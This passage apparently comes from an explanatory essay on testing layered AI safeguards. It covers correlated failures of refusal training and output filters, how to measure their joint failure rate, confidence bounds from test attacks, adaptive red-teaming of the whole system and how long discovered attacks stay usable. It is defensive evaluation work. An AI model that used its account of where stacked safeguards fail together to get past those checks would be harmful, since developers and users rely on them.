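P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

A developer can multiply two safeguards' overall failure rates only if the second works as well on requests that got past the first as on any others. Suppose refusal training fails on 1 per cent of test attacks and an output filter misses 1 per cent of harmful answers in general. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of one attack in 10,000. But if the filter misses 30 per cent of the harmful answers produced by successful attacks, the true rate is three in 1,000, or 30 times as high.

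Ordinary records may not show how often all the layers fail together, because when one layer blocks a request, later layers may not process it. To measure this joint failure rate, developers would have to run every layer on the same test cases, including those that an earlier layer would have blocked. They should also publish the rate separately for each combination of attack type, subject and language. An attacker will choose the combination with the highest rate, so the average is little use. Agents that work in teams need to be tested as teams, with access to one another's work.

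If 3,000 random test attacks produce no joint failure, a developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 for attacks of that kind. The result doesn't cover new kinds of attack. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system against attacks designed for its layers. The testers should have whatever feedback and practice models a real attacker could obtain.

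The comparison between teams suggested earlier for car sensors would also show how much effort a safeguard adds to an attack, if the teams counted closed accounts as well as hours and spending. It should be much easier to run for language models, because the testers don't need a closed track or special equipment.

Developers should also measure how long an attack keeps working after someone finds it. Many people can use an attack that takes a day to find and works for a month. If the developer detects the attack and fixes the flaw within an hour, attackers will spend most of their time searching for the next one.
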